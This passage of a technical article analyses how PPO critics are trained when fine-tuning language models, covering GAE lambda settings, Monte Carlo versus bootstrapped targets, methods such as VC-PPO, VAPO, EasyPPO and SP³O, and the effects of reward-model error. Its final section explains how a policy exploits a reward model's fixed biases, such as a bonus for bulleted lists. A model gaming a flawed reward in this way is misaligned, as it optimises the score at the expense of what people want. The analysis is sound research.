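Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for fine-tuning language models. Yuan and colleagues trace it to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and returns vary widely. A language model's response usually gets one score at the end, so they doubt that the critic needs the noise reduction that comes from setting λ below 1. Earlier results in deep reinforcement learning are consistent with this doubt. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) compared bootstrapping with Monte Carlo estimation in environments designed to vary how rare and how delayed the rewards were. Bootstrapping beat Monte Carlo over an infinite horizon, but Monte Carlo over a finite horizon did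 no worse than bootstrapping, even with rare or delayed rewards. Responses have a last token, so they are closer to the finite-horizon case.

### Why PPO collapsed on long responses

Yuan and colleagues developed VC-PPO after ordinary PPO failed on long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics without a KL penalty. A program checked only the final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. As is common in RLHF, the baseline set λ to 0.95 and started the critic from a reward model's weights. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward was unlikely to favour short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

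A reward model is trained to score a response only at its last token, so its outputs at earlier positions are unconstrained. Here, those outputs were lower for less complete text. A critic that starts from these weights therefore predicts rising values along the response, even if the policy's real chance of success stays the same. Each rise adds credit to the token just written. GAE adds up the rises from each token onward, so it overestimated the advantages of early tokens the most.

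This bias would shorten responses for much the same reason that a lagging critic would when its predictions are too low. Suppose the true value is constant, but the critic's prediction starts too low and rises by u per token until it is correct at the end. With 1,000 tokens left, the prediction is 1,000u too low. If the policy ends the response there, the last temporal-difference error is the reward minus that low prediction, so the token that ends the response gets a bonus of 1,000u. A token that continues the response gets only about 20u at λ = 0.95, because GAE discounts the later rises. With λ = 1, both tokens would get 1,000u, so the bias would not favour ending or continuing.

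The same starting point may have been less harmful in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, where responses had at most 48 tokens. At the first token of a 48-token response, continuing would earn about 39% of the bonus for ending, compared with 2% in the 1,000-token case.

Yuan and colleagues' first remedy is value pretraining, which trains the critic on Monte Carlo returns from a frozen policy before reinforcement learning starts. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens made success more likely. With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on the AIME contest was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They attribute the drop at 150 to overfitting, but they report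 no repeated runs, so it could also be chance.

### Separate values of λ for the actor and the critic

The second remedy, decoupled GAE, calculates the advantages with one λ and the critic's targets with another. In VC-PPO, the critic uses λ = 1, while the policy can use a lower λ to reduce the noise in its updates. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a direct weight of only about 5 × 10⁻²³ in the advantage of a token 1,000 positions before the end. That token still gets useful feedback because the critic learned from final rewards at every position, so a change in its predictions is evidence about the eventual outcome.

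The runs below had a context limit of 8,000 tokens, and the scores are the percentage of AIME problems solved in one attempt.

| Method | Value pretraining | Critic's λ | Actor's λ | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, scored 35.8 under the same 8,000-token limit. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The paper's introduction cites an improvement over PPO from 5.6 to 49.0, but the two runs had different context limits. At 8,000 tokens, the improvement is still large, from 5.6 to 41.9.

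These results are better evidence about the actor's λ than about the critic's. The paper also lists a version without decoupled GAE, which scored 29.4, but it may not show what happens when the critic bootstraps. Its results match the last row of the table on three of the four reported measures, including AIME, so both entries may describe the same kind of run, with λ = 1 for both networks and therefore no bootstrapping in the critic.

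When the actor's λ is below 1, a critic's errors can bias the policy update. Training the critic on Monte Carlo targets avoids one source of error, but any remaining errors can still cause bias. Yuan and colleagues also argue mathematically that any critic can supply the policy's advantages without adding bias, but their derivation shows only that the prediction for the current state drops out of the expected gradient. The predictions for later states remain, and they depend on the token chosen.

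### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ covers the same number of tokens in every response. At 0.95 the sum of the weights in GAE is about 20, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made this sum proportional to the length L:

1/(1 − λ) = αL, so λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

This length-adaptive λ applies only to the policy's advantages, and the critic keeps λ = 1. The weight of the final reward at the first token is now

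(1 − 1/(αL))^(L − 1)

For a long response, the logarithm of 1 − 1/(αL) is close to −1/(αL). Multiplying by L − 1 gives roughly −1/α, so the weight approaches exp(−1/α) however long the response is. More generally, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of about exp(−f/α) for a reward that lies a fraction f of the response ahead.

| λ | Weight at first of 100 tokens | First of 1,000 | First of 10,000 |
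|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.006 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Fixed at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

VAPO uses α = 0.05. The weight at the first token hardly depends on length, but it is negligible, so the outcome still affects the training of early tokens almost entirely through the critic. In practice, the setting changes how far ahead GAE's weights extend. For a 10,000-token response, the sum of the weights rises from 20 at λ = 0.95 to 500. For responses shorter than 400 tokens, it falls below 20, so their advantage estimates depend more on the critic than at λ = 0.95.

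VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024 with the same kind of 32-billion-parameter model and a verifiable reward, and three repeats of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61. The score fell to 45 without length-adaptive λ, to 33 without decoupled GAE, and to 11 without value pretraining. The paper attributes the 27-point loss from removing decoupled GAE to the final reward fading as it passes back through the response, which suggests that the critic in that run did learn from bootstrapped targets. If so, this is a more direct test than VC-PPO's, and the loss is far larger than the differences between the repeated runs.

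### Why a high explained variance can mislead

Qi and colleagues tested the critic's target more carefully while developing Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). They used the small model and the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems from their warm-up test, with a reward of 1 or 0. Because the set is small and solvable, a sound method should bring the reward close to 1, so a failure indicates a problem in the optimisation rather than a lack of ability in the model. They changed one component at a time and also tracked scores on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set.

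Standard PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change in each token's probability instead of the ratio of new to old probability. Lowering λ to 0.99 for both networks made training unstable again. They kept 0.99 as a stress test because it lets more of the critic's error into the policy update. They first restricted the critic's output to the range of possible rewards.

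They then compared two targets for the critic, keeping the policy's λ at 0.99 in both runs. With the bootstrapped target (λ = 0.99), explained variance quickly rose to nearly 1, but the policy's training remained unstable. With the Monte Carlo target, the reward was more stable and improved faster. Only the critic's target differed between the runs, so this is the clearest evidence here that bootstrapping in the target does harm. The comparison covers only one small model, trained repeatedly on the same set of problems.

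Explained variance was so high because the critic's old predictions made up most of the target. Suppose a critic predicts 0.8 at every token of responses written in a confident tone and 0.2 at every token of the others, although half the responses in each group succeed. A thousand tokens before the end, the bootstrapped targets at λ = 0.99 are almost exactly 0.8 and 0.2, so the critic's explained variance is nearly 1. Against the actual rewards, the errors have a variance of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 and the rewards a variance of 0.25, so explained variance is −0.36. The critic predicts rewards worse than a constant would, but this can't be detected by comparing its predictions with its own targets.

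Computing explained variance against the observed returns avoids this mistake, whatever target the critic trains on. When Qi and colleagues trained the critic on Monte Carlo targets, the reported explained variance dropped to a more plausible level because it now measured how well the critic predicted the final reward.

The same study later compared three settings for the policy's λ while the critic used Monte Carlo targets. A fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but the AIME score peaked early and then declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token, was the best compromise.

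### Using λ = 1 for both networks

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that PPO can also work without bootstrapping in either the policy or critic updates. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with γ = λ = 1, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. The largest scored 48.1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's critic-free R1-Zero method had reached 47.0 from the same base model with about ten times as many training steps. Reward rose quickly and settled near 0.8 with λ = 1, but rose slowly and fluctuated with λ = 0.95, where response length was also unstable.

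That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's target, because the actor and critic shared the same λ. It also seems to conflict with VC-PPO, where setting the actor's λ to 0.95 worked much better than setting it to 1. The findings are compatible if bootstrapping in the critic's target caused most of the trouble in Hu and colleagues' run, because VC-PPO's critic always learned from final rewards. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the apparent conflict.

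One such difference may be the number of responses in each policy update. Wei and colleagues kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied how much the policy's advantages relied on the critic. As batches grew, the versions that relied heavily on the critic were the first to lose their lead over GRPO. Averaging over more responses reduces noise but not a bias they all share. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 responses per round, which favours a high λ for the actor.

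Recent systems still differ on the actor's λ, but many set the critic's to 1. Like Yang and colleagues, Venkatraman and colleagues use λ = 1 for both networks, and they advise against lower values for language models in general because they introduce bias. *TPPO* (2026), which changes how the critic represents values along a response, varies the actor's λ in its experiments but keeps the critic's at 1.

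### When bootstrapping could still help the critic

Bootstrapping has a statistical advantage when many paths pass through the same state. Suppose ten openings all lead to one intermediate state, from which the policy succeeds 60% of the time. With one response per opening, Monte Carlo labels each opening 1 or 0. Bootstrapping can label all ten near 0.6, because the critic has learned the shared state's value from all ten responses. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) proves that the gain in accuracy depends on how much the paths share states, and that there is no gain without sharing.

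In language generation, two different partial responses never lead to the same state, since the state includes all the text so far. A critic could still predict similar values for two solutions that have reached the same equation, or for two agents that have left a computer in the same condition. But a network trained on Monte Carlo targets can also generalise between similar texts, so bootstrapping would have to improve on that generalisation to have an advantage here. The experiments with language models described above do not measure whether it does.

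When training begins before a response is complete, there is no final reward yet, so the critic's prediction at the cut-off has to replace it. T-PPO estimates advantages from partial responses this way, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that the method made training up to 2.5 times faster. The critic's target could also use this prediction until the response is finished, then switch to the actual reward.

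### Do the findings apply to preference rewards?

The tests of VC-PPO, VAPO, BPCO's target and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* all used verifiable rewards. A preference score would fade in the same way, even over responses of ordinary length. At λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at the first of 300 tokens. The problem with starting the critic from a reward model should also arise with preference scores, since the practice comes from RLHF. The benefit of Monte Carlo targets is less certain because it depends on how widely returns vary compared with the critic's errors, which may be different for a reward model's graded scores than for pass-or-fail rewards.

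Qi and colleagues also tried their method on open-ended prompts, where another language model scored each response against a written rubric. Both their critics and the baseline's critic learned successfully from Monte Carlo targets, so the experiment does not compare these targets with bootstrapping.

The most direct evidence comes from *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which ran PPO for RLHF with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 and got the highest reward with λ = 1. The paper argues that a pretrained language model is a stable enough starting point that reducing noise further isn't worth the bias. This supports relying on observed rewards in RLHF, but the comparison was about the advantages, and it doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from changing the critic's target alone.

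## How noisy is one sampled response as a training label?

If the policy earns a reward of 1 from some state half the time and 0 otherwise, every Monte Carlo target misses the true value of 0.5 by 0.5. For a success probability p, the variance of the return is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here. The average return over n independent continuations has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 continuations, whereas PPO normally samples only one from each state.

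Pass-or-fail returns are noisiest at even odds. At p = 0.9 the variance is 0.09, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. The noise also tends to fall as the response gets longer, because the variance at the prompt splits into two parts:

Var(G | prompt) = E[Var(G | sₜ)] + Var(V(sₜ))

Suppose half the responses to a prompt reach a state with value 0.8 and the other half reach one with value 0.2. The variance of the return is 0.25 at the prompt and 0.16 at each of the later states. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two states' values. Labels are therefore noisiest, on average, at the start of a response, when the text contains the fewest clues about the outcome.

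### Many labels from few outcomes

At λ = 1 with a single reward at the end, a batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each gives the critic 512,000 labels but only 512 outcomes. If a response passes by luck, its labels are too high at every position, so averaging over its tokens doesn't remove the error. If the value is near 0.5 throughout, the average of 512,000 independent labels would have a standard error of 0.0007, but with only 512 outcomes the standard error is 0.022.

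The developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ran into the same problem with their value network, which predicted the winner from a board position. Training it on whole games led to overfitting because successive positions are strongly correlated, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025). They then had the program play 30 million games against itself and kept one position from each, as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes. A game of Go has about 200 positions, so they discarded more than 99% of their labels. PPO for language models usually trains on every token position.

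### How the noise enters the critic's gradient

A short derivation by Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, shows how much of a critic update is noise. The gradient for the value head is, as before, the error times the last hidden vector h, or (V − G)h for a prediction V. If μ is the true value, the average gradient is (V − μ)h, so noise leaves the ideal prediction unchanged. It does change the size of individual gradients. The expected squared error splits into prediction error and noise, as in the first section, which gives

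E[‖gradient‖² | s] = ‖h‖² × [(V − μ)² + Var(G | s)]

If the critic is off by 0.1 and the return has a variance of 0.25, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.25, and noise makes up 96% of it. If the critic is off by only 0.05, noise makes up 99%. So as the critic improves, its updates consist increasingly of noise, which is also why the fast-moving critic in the earlier lag calculation had such a large error.

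Averaging the gradient over 32 responses to the same prompt reduces the noise at the prompt itself to 0.25/32, or about 0.008, slightly less than the 0.01 from the prediction error. But the responses diverge after a few tokens, and from then on each state has only one outcome.

The noise would average out for every prompt with unlimited data, but it doesn't in a finite batch, where the prompts with the most variable returns contribute most of it. Suppose the critic's predictions are off by 0.1 from the expected return on two prompts, whose returns have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. The expected squared errors are 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 and 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, a ratio of 13. Chance variation in the first prompt's return then determines much of the update, which also shifts the prediction for the second prompt because all prompts share the critic's weights.

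Zhou and colleagues found that prompts with more variable returns produced larger critic gradients in a 9-billion-parameter model learning to write code. They used 512 responses at each of three points in training. The pattern was stronger at the later checkpoints, as the formula implies if the prediction error shrinks. It was less regular on mathematics problems.

### Giving noisy prompts less weight

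Their remedy, part of a method called EasyPPO, divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation σ of its returns. The bracket then becomes

((V − μ)/σ)² + 1

so noise contributes the same amount for every prompt. In the example, the two brackets change from 0.26 and 0.02 to 1.04 and 2. The quiet prompt now counts for more, which is reasonable, since an error of 0.1 is easier to detect there.

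Classical weighted regression divides by the variance instead, which gives the most precise estimates if the variances are known. That would give the quiet prompt 25 times the weight of the noisy one, compared with 5 times under EasyPPO. EasyPPO's milder weighting seems safer because the training program estimates each standard deviation from only 16 or 32 responses.

A group of responses with identical rewards has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the method also needs a floor on that estimate. For rewards with range Δ and groups of n responses, Zhou and colleagues propose a floor of Δ/(2√n), which is 0.125 for 16 pass-or-fail responses. A group with no passes then gets about twice the weight of a group with one pass.

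Using the same responses both to set the weight and as labels creates a small bias. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, all 16 responses fail in 44% of rounds, and those rounds get the highest weight. Over many rounds, the weighted average of the labels is about 0.03 instead of 0.05. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the responses can introduce bias, but found that doing so worked well. At λ = 1, an error of 0.02 in the baseline would matter little, though more data would not remove it.

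Dividing by a standard deviation is riskier in the policy's update than in the critic's loss, because reweighting the advantages changes the objective the policy optimizes. GRPO usually divides its advantages this way, and Wei and colleagues warn that this can give too much weight to uninformative groups, especially with continuous rewards, where groups' standard deviations can differ by orders of magnitude. Apart from the bias above, reweighting the critic's loss doesn't change the correct prediction at each state, though it does affect which prompts a critic fits best when it can't fit them all.

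### Limiting the damage from outliers

Some gradients are still large after the weighting. Most training programs clip the critic's gradient at a maximum length c. If one extreme response triggers the clipping, it also scales down the contribution of every other response in the same mini-batch. EasyPPO therefore splits the critic's batch into four mini-batches and takes one clipped step on each, so that clipping caused by one outlier affects at most a quarter of the batch.

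If a batch of B responses is split into mini-batches of m, replacing one response's gradient with an arbitrary vector can change the average clipped gradient by at most 2cm/B. With B = 512 and c = 1, the bound is 2 for a single mini-batch and 0.5 for four mini-batches. Smaller mini-batches lower the bound, but each one averages over fewer responses, so the variance of its gradient grows in proportion to 1/m. The bound assumes that the critic's weights stay fixed between mini-batches, but in practice they change.

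Zhou and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 mini-batches on the coding task, lowering the learning rate as the number of steps rose. Explained variance rose above zero sooner with more mini-batches, but later in training it was highest with 4 and 8. That fits the decomposition, since averaging matters more once most of the gradient is noise, but clipping and the optimiser's behaviour also changed with the number of mini-batches.

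### How well did EasyPPO work?

The main experiments cover three tasks with verifiable rewards. FrontierCS has open-ended programming problems with graded scores, AIME24 is a mathematics contest with pass-or-fail answers, and in Search-R1 a model answers questions by running several searches. All runs used 9-billion-parameter Qwen models, λ = 1 and 30 steps of critic warm-up. The KL penalty was a separate term in the policy's loss, so it didn't enter the returns. One baseline, HL-Gauss PPO, trains its critic to output a probability distribution over possible returns. The table gives each method's best validation score on a scale of 0 to 100.

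| Method | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished responses excluded from the policy's update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The difference in stability was larger than the best scores suggest. Every baseline collapsed on at least one task, and on Search-R1 three of the four baselines fell to nearly zero after a promising start. EasyPPO did not collapse on any of the three tasks over 200 to 300 updates.

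But the table reports only one run per method and task. On AIME24 the lead over PPO is 1.46 points, measured on 30 problems with 32 answers each. If those 960 answers were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone, so this lead could easily be due to chance. The comparison also omits one of VAPO's original components, an extra loss on correct responses.

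EasyPPO's critic also took four optimiser steps per batch, while the baselines took one at the same learning rate, so part of its advantage could come from a critic that learns faster. An ablation on FrontierCS makes it unlikely that this explains the whole advantage. Without noise weighting, performance collapsed and did not recover when training used four mini-batches, and dropped but then recovered when it used one. Adding the weighting kept training stable in both cases. Because only the weighting changed in each comparison, the ablation is better evidence for the weighting than the main table is, though it also lacks repeated runs.

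In the one study of repeated runs, also on FrontierCS, Zhou and colleagues ran EasyPPO and the strongest baseline, PPO with unfinished responses excluded from the policy's update, three times each with different initial critics. Two of the baseline runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did. If the method made no difference, and two of the six runs collapsed, both would be baseline runs one time in five. The result is encouraging, but six runs are too few to establish that EasyPPO makes collapse less likely.

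Explained variance has to be read together with the task score here too. On FrontierCS, the HL-Gauss critic's explained variance approached 1 only after its policy had collapsed, presumably because a failed policy's rewards are easy to predict.

The gradient formula does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies to RLHF. Of the three tasks, FrontierCS is the most like RLHF, since its scores are graded and their spread varies by prompt. The spread of a reward model's scores probably varies by prompt too, and is narrow for answers to a simple factual question and wide for responses to a request to write a story. The floor would need a new value on the reward model's scale, and the method needs several responses per prompt, which many RLHF systems do not sample.

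### What happens if the critic never sees unfinished responses?

A response that reaches the length limit is cut off, and its reward may be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning so far. Engineers who train without a critic often drop such responses from the update. Zhou and colleagues show that dropping them from a critic's training data changes what PPO optimises, even though it removes noise.

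Suppose half the responses to a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the other half are cut off and earn 0. The value of the prompt is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished responses learns 0.8. A typical finished response then gets an advantage of 0 instead of the 0.4 it would get from an accurate critic, so the policy gets no credit for finishing.

To see what the policy optimises instead, let C stand for the event that a response finishes. The average reward among finished responses is

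E[R | C] = Σ π(τ)R(τ) / P(C), summed over finished responses τ

Differentiating this quotient with respect to the policy's weights gives

∇E[R | C] = E[(R − E[R | C]) ∇log π(τ) | C]

The right-hand side equals the average policy update when both networks ignore unfinished responses and the critic is accurate for the rest. Training therefore pushes up the average reward among finished responses, and the chance of finishing is not part of the objective. A change that raised this average from 0.8 to 0.9 but cut the share of finished responses from 50% to 30% would improve the objective, even though the average reward over all responses would fall from 0.40 to 0.27.

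If the critic trains on all responses and only the policy's update leaves out the unfinished ones, the average update gains a term:

∇E[R | C] + (E[R | C] − E[R]) ∇log P(C)

In the example, the factor in front of ∇log P(C) is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the update pushes the policy towards finishing. The update is still biased because it leaves out part of the data, but the bias disappears as unfinished responses become rare. The derivation treats a whole response as one action, so the identity may not hold exactly when there is a separate prediction at every token.

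The experiments support keeping unfinished responses in the critic's data more strongly than they support removing them from the policy's. On the coding task, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, excluding unfinished responses from both updates raised the reward among finished responses, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. With no exclusions, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Excluding unfinished responses from the policy's update alone gave the best overall reward, though it still dropped sharply near step 160. On mathematics problems, excluding them from both updates again increased the share of unfinished responses and lowered scores. Excluding them only from the policy's update ended in a collapse, and its best score was below that of PPO with no exclusions.

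The derivation doesn't require a pass-or-fail reward, so the warning also applies to RLHF. There, the extra term encourages finishing only if unfinished responses score lower on average than finished ones, which might not be true if the reward model favours long answers.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that a critic's predictions within a response are too smooth, even though its training labels are noisy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards, no KL penalty and λ = 1. They then stopped each of 64 responses at 19 points and had the policy continue from each point 128 to 256 times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the value at that point, with a standard error of at most about 0.04.

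These estimates often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly level. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic got better at separating responses that would pass from those that would fail, but its predictions varied less within each response.

*TPPO*, which shares several authors with that study, reports the same problem in an 8-billion-parameter model. When the policy wrongly claimed in one response that an equation had only one solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across many responses, the critic did no better than chance at predicting the direction of change, getting it right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end.

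Part of that poor result may come from measurement error. Each estimate used 128 continuations, so the difference between two estimates can have a standard error of about 0.06, and the measured direction of a small change is partly due to chance. But when the researchers trained a critic for a fixed policy and counted only changes larger than one standard error, it still got the direction right just 51.19% of the time, so a moving target can't be the only cause.

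### Does the loss itself favour flat predictions?

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared error. Let vₜ be the critic's prediction at token t of a response with T tokens and final reward R, and let v̄ be the mean of the predictions. Write each error as

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

The deviations vₜ − v̄ add up to zero, so the cross term disappears when the errors are squared and averaged:

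(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The loss is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the response. In the four-token example from the first section, the predictions were 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 and the reward was 1. The mean prediction is 0.55, so its squared error is 0.2025. Adding the variance, 0.0125, gives 0.215, which is the average of the four squared errors. Li and colleagues call the variance an implicit penalty because, for a given mean, the loss is lowest when all predictions are equal.

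The identity is correct, but it can't explain flattening by itself, because it only rewrites the ordinary squared error. With unlimited data, the true values still minimize that error, however sharply they change.

A small example shows how both can be true. A prompt has value 0.5, and from it the policy is equally likely to reach state A, which has value 0.9, or state B, which has value 0.1. The critic makes one prediction at the prompt and one at the later state.

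| Critic | Error of the mean prediction | Variance within the response | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.5 everywhere | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Predicts the true values | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The variance penalty adds 0.04 to the accurate critic's loss, but the critic's better mean prediction lowers the loss by 0.12, because responses that pass through A usually do succeed. The penalty favours a constant prediction on a single response, but over many responses the link between states and outcomes outweighs it.

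Flattening must therefore come from limited data, from the way the critic is optimised, or from a network that can't represent the changes. Limited data is a plausible cause because the labels are so noisy. Distinguishing a state with a value of 0.5 from one with a value of 0.6 takes roughly 200 outcomes from each, if the measured difference is to be about twice its standard error. PPO provides one outcome per state, so the critic has to pool evidence from similar states in other responses. The overall level of a response is much easier to learn, since all its tokens have the same label.

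Correlation between tokens adds to the difficulty. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so their hidden vectors are similar, and so are their gradients. If a response passes, the gradients at nearly all its positions raise the prediction, and their sum mostly raises the predictions at all positions together. Learning a difference between two positions depends on the small part of their hidden vectors that differs. Li and colleagues found that gradients at different positions were highly similar throughout training, though less so the farther apart the positions were.

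They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critics' predictions became smoother and less accurate. A larger grid spreads the same training over more states, so this result is also consistent with a shortage of data.

How much a flat critic harms the policy depends on λ. At λ = 1, flatness only adds noise, like any other error in the baseline. At state A, predicting 0.5 instead of 0.9 raises the mean squared advantage from 0.09 to 0.25. A lower λ makes the harm worse because the advantages depend on changes in the predictions from token to token. If those changes are all near zero, a token far from the end gets almost no feedback.

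### Training the critic on three tokens per response

Li and colleagues propose a remedy much like AlphaGo's. Their method, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with an extra point at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and these predictions are used to compute the policy's advantages. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and on six that test other kinds of reasoning.

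| Model | Method | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | PPO | 37.60 | 51.95 |
| | GRPO | 39.26 | 56.44 |
| | SP³O | 45.57 | 59.28 |
| 8 billion parameters | PPO | 48.50 | 64.38 |
| | GRPO | 47.91 | 64.91 |
| | SP³O | 50.51 | 66.37 |

Surprisingly, discarding more than 99% of the critic's labels improved the policy. On mathematics, the smaller model gained 8 points but the larger one gained only 2, and the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary across training runs.

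SP³O's critic also followed the changes within a response more closely than PPO's. After subtracting each response's average, its squared error was 36% lower than PPO's at 30% of the way through the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. SP³O trains on these same positions, so the figures may overstate its advantage.

The ablations on the smaller model are harder to reconcile with the proposed causes. Training on 3, 4 or 8 points per response worked well, while 16 or 64 points did little better than training on every token, which supports the idea that nearby labels are redundant. But training on three randomly placed points scored 36.59, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, while training on points at 20%, 50% and 80% scored 44.65. Three random points are rarely close together, since the closest two are on average an eighth of the response apart, which is hundreds of tokens in a long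 response. If redundancy between neighbours were the main problem, random placement should have produced much of the gain.

The variance penalty doesn't explain the pattern well either. For predictions that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a response, the variance is 0.083 over all tokens and 0.06 over the three chosen points, so the penalty at those points is nearly as large as it is over all tokens. SP³O also gives every response about equal weight in the critic's loss, whereas averaging over all tokens gives an 8,000-token response eight times the weight of a 1,000-token one. But random placement and the 64-point version weight responses the same way, and neither did well.

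Covering the end of the response may matter more. Removing the extra point at 95% lowered accuracy from 45.57 to 44.10 and raised the share of repetitive responses from 1.12% to 18.33%. Random placement may have failed partly because it often leaves the last part of a response without a label. Repeated runs with random placement and a fixed final point would help separate these explanations.

In RLHF, flattening should depend on how many tokens share an outcome. Ziegler and colleagues' early style tasks gave the critic 24 labels per score, while responses in these experiments could run to 8,192 tokens, so flattening is probably milder for short responses in preference training. With the λ of 0.95 that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, each token has its own target, so the split into a mean error and a variance no longer holds in this simple form. Neither Li and colleagues nor *TPPO*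 tested a critic trained on a reward model's scores.

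## What does an imperfect reward model do to the critic's target?

The critic learns to predict the reward model's score, whether or not that score is right. Leaving the KL penalty aside, write the score of a finished response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x, y)

where q is the score that would match people's real preferences and b is the reward model's error. The value of a state is then

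V(s) = E[q | s] + E[b | s]

so even a perfect critic predicts the average error along with the average quality. Engineers often call all such error "noise", but its effect on the target depends on where it comes from. It can be a fixed mistake, a jump between similar responses, fresh noise from a judge or rater, or an error that changes during training.

### A frozen reward model repeats its mistakes

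A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so scoring a response again reveals nothing about the score's error. Suppose the reward model adds 1 to any answer with a bulleted list, people don't care about lists, and the policy starts a list in half its answers. The critic's prediction will be 0.5 too high at the prompt and 1 too high once a list has begun, so starting a list will have an advantage of +0.5. More data makes the estimate of this advantage more precise but doesn't correct it, and the policy learns to write lists.

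### Scores that jump between similar responses

A reward model can also give very different scores to two nearly identical responses. The critic makes most of its predictions before the response is fully written, so it can't predict these jumps in score. If the jumps average zero and are unrelated to quality, they make the returns noisier without changing the value. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the jumps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the return rises from 1 to 1.25.

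PPO can turn random errors in the reward model's scores into a bias. Suppose the policy has 16 equally good ways to word an answer, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The highest-scoring wording is overrated by 0.88 on average. If the policy settles on that wording, the reward rises by that much with no gain in quality, and an accurate critic raises its prediction by the same amount.

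Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well reward models handle small changes in wording in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*. They paired similar instructions that need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models. Reward models with 7 billion parameters scored the matching answer above the other in 53.6% of cases, barely better than chance. Humans scored 82.8%, although this figure comes from the researchers' own votes on 100 examples. The same kind of reward model was right 75.6% of the time on ordinary preference comparisons, so a standard test would not have revealed the weakness.

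This failure is mostly a fixed error, because the scores stayed the same when they should have changed. The same study found reward models vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which often alter only a few words. This finding is closer to evidence of jumps in the score.

To see whether the weakness affects RLHF, Shen and colleagues trained two policies on Stack Exchange questions, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model that had extra training on the paired instructions. Human raters judged answers to 500 questions, and the average usefulness rating was 50.9% with the standard model and 57.8% with the more consistent one. Relevance and factuality hardly changed. This is direct evidence that improving a learned preference reward model improves the policy, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came through the critic.

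### Noise from judges and human raters

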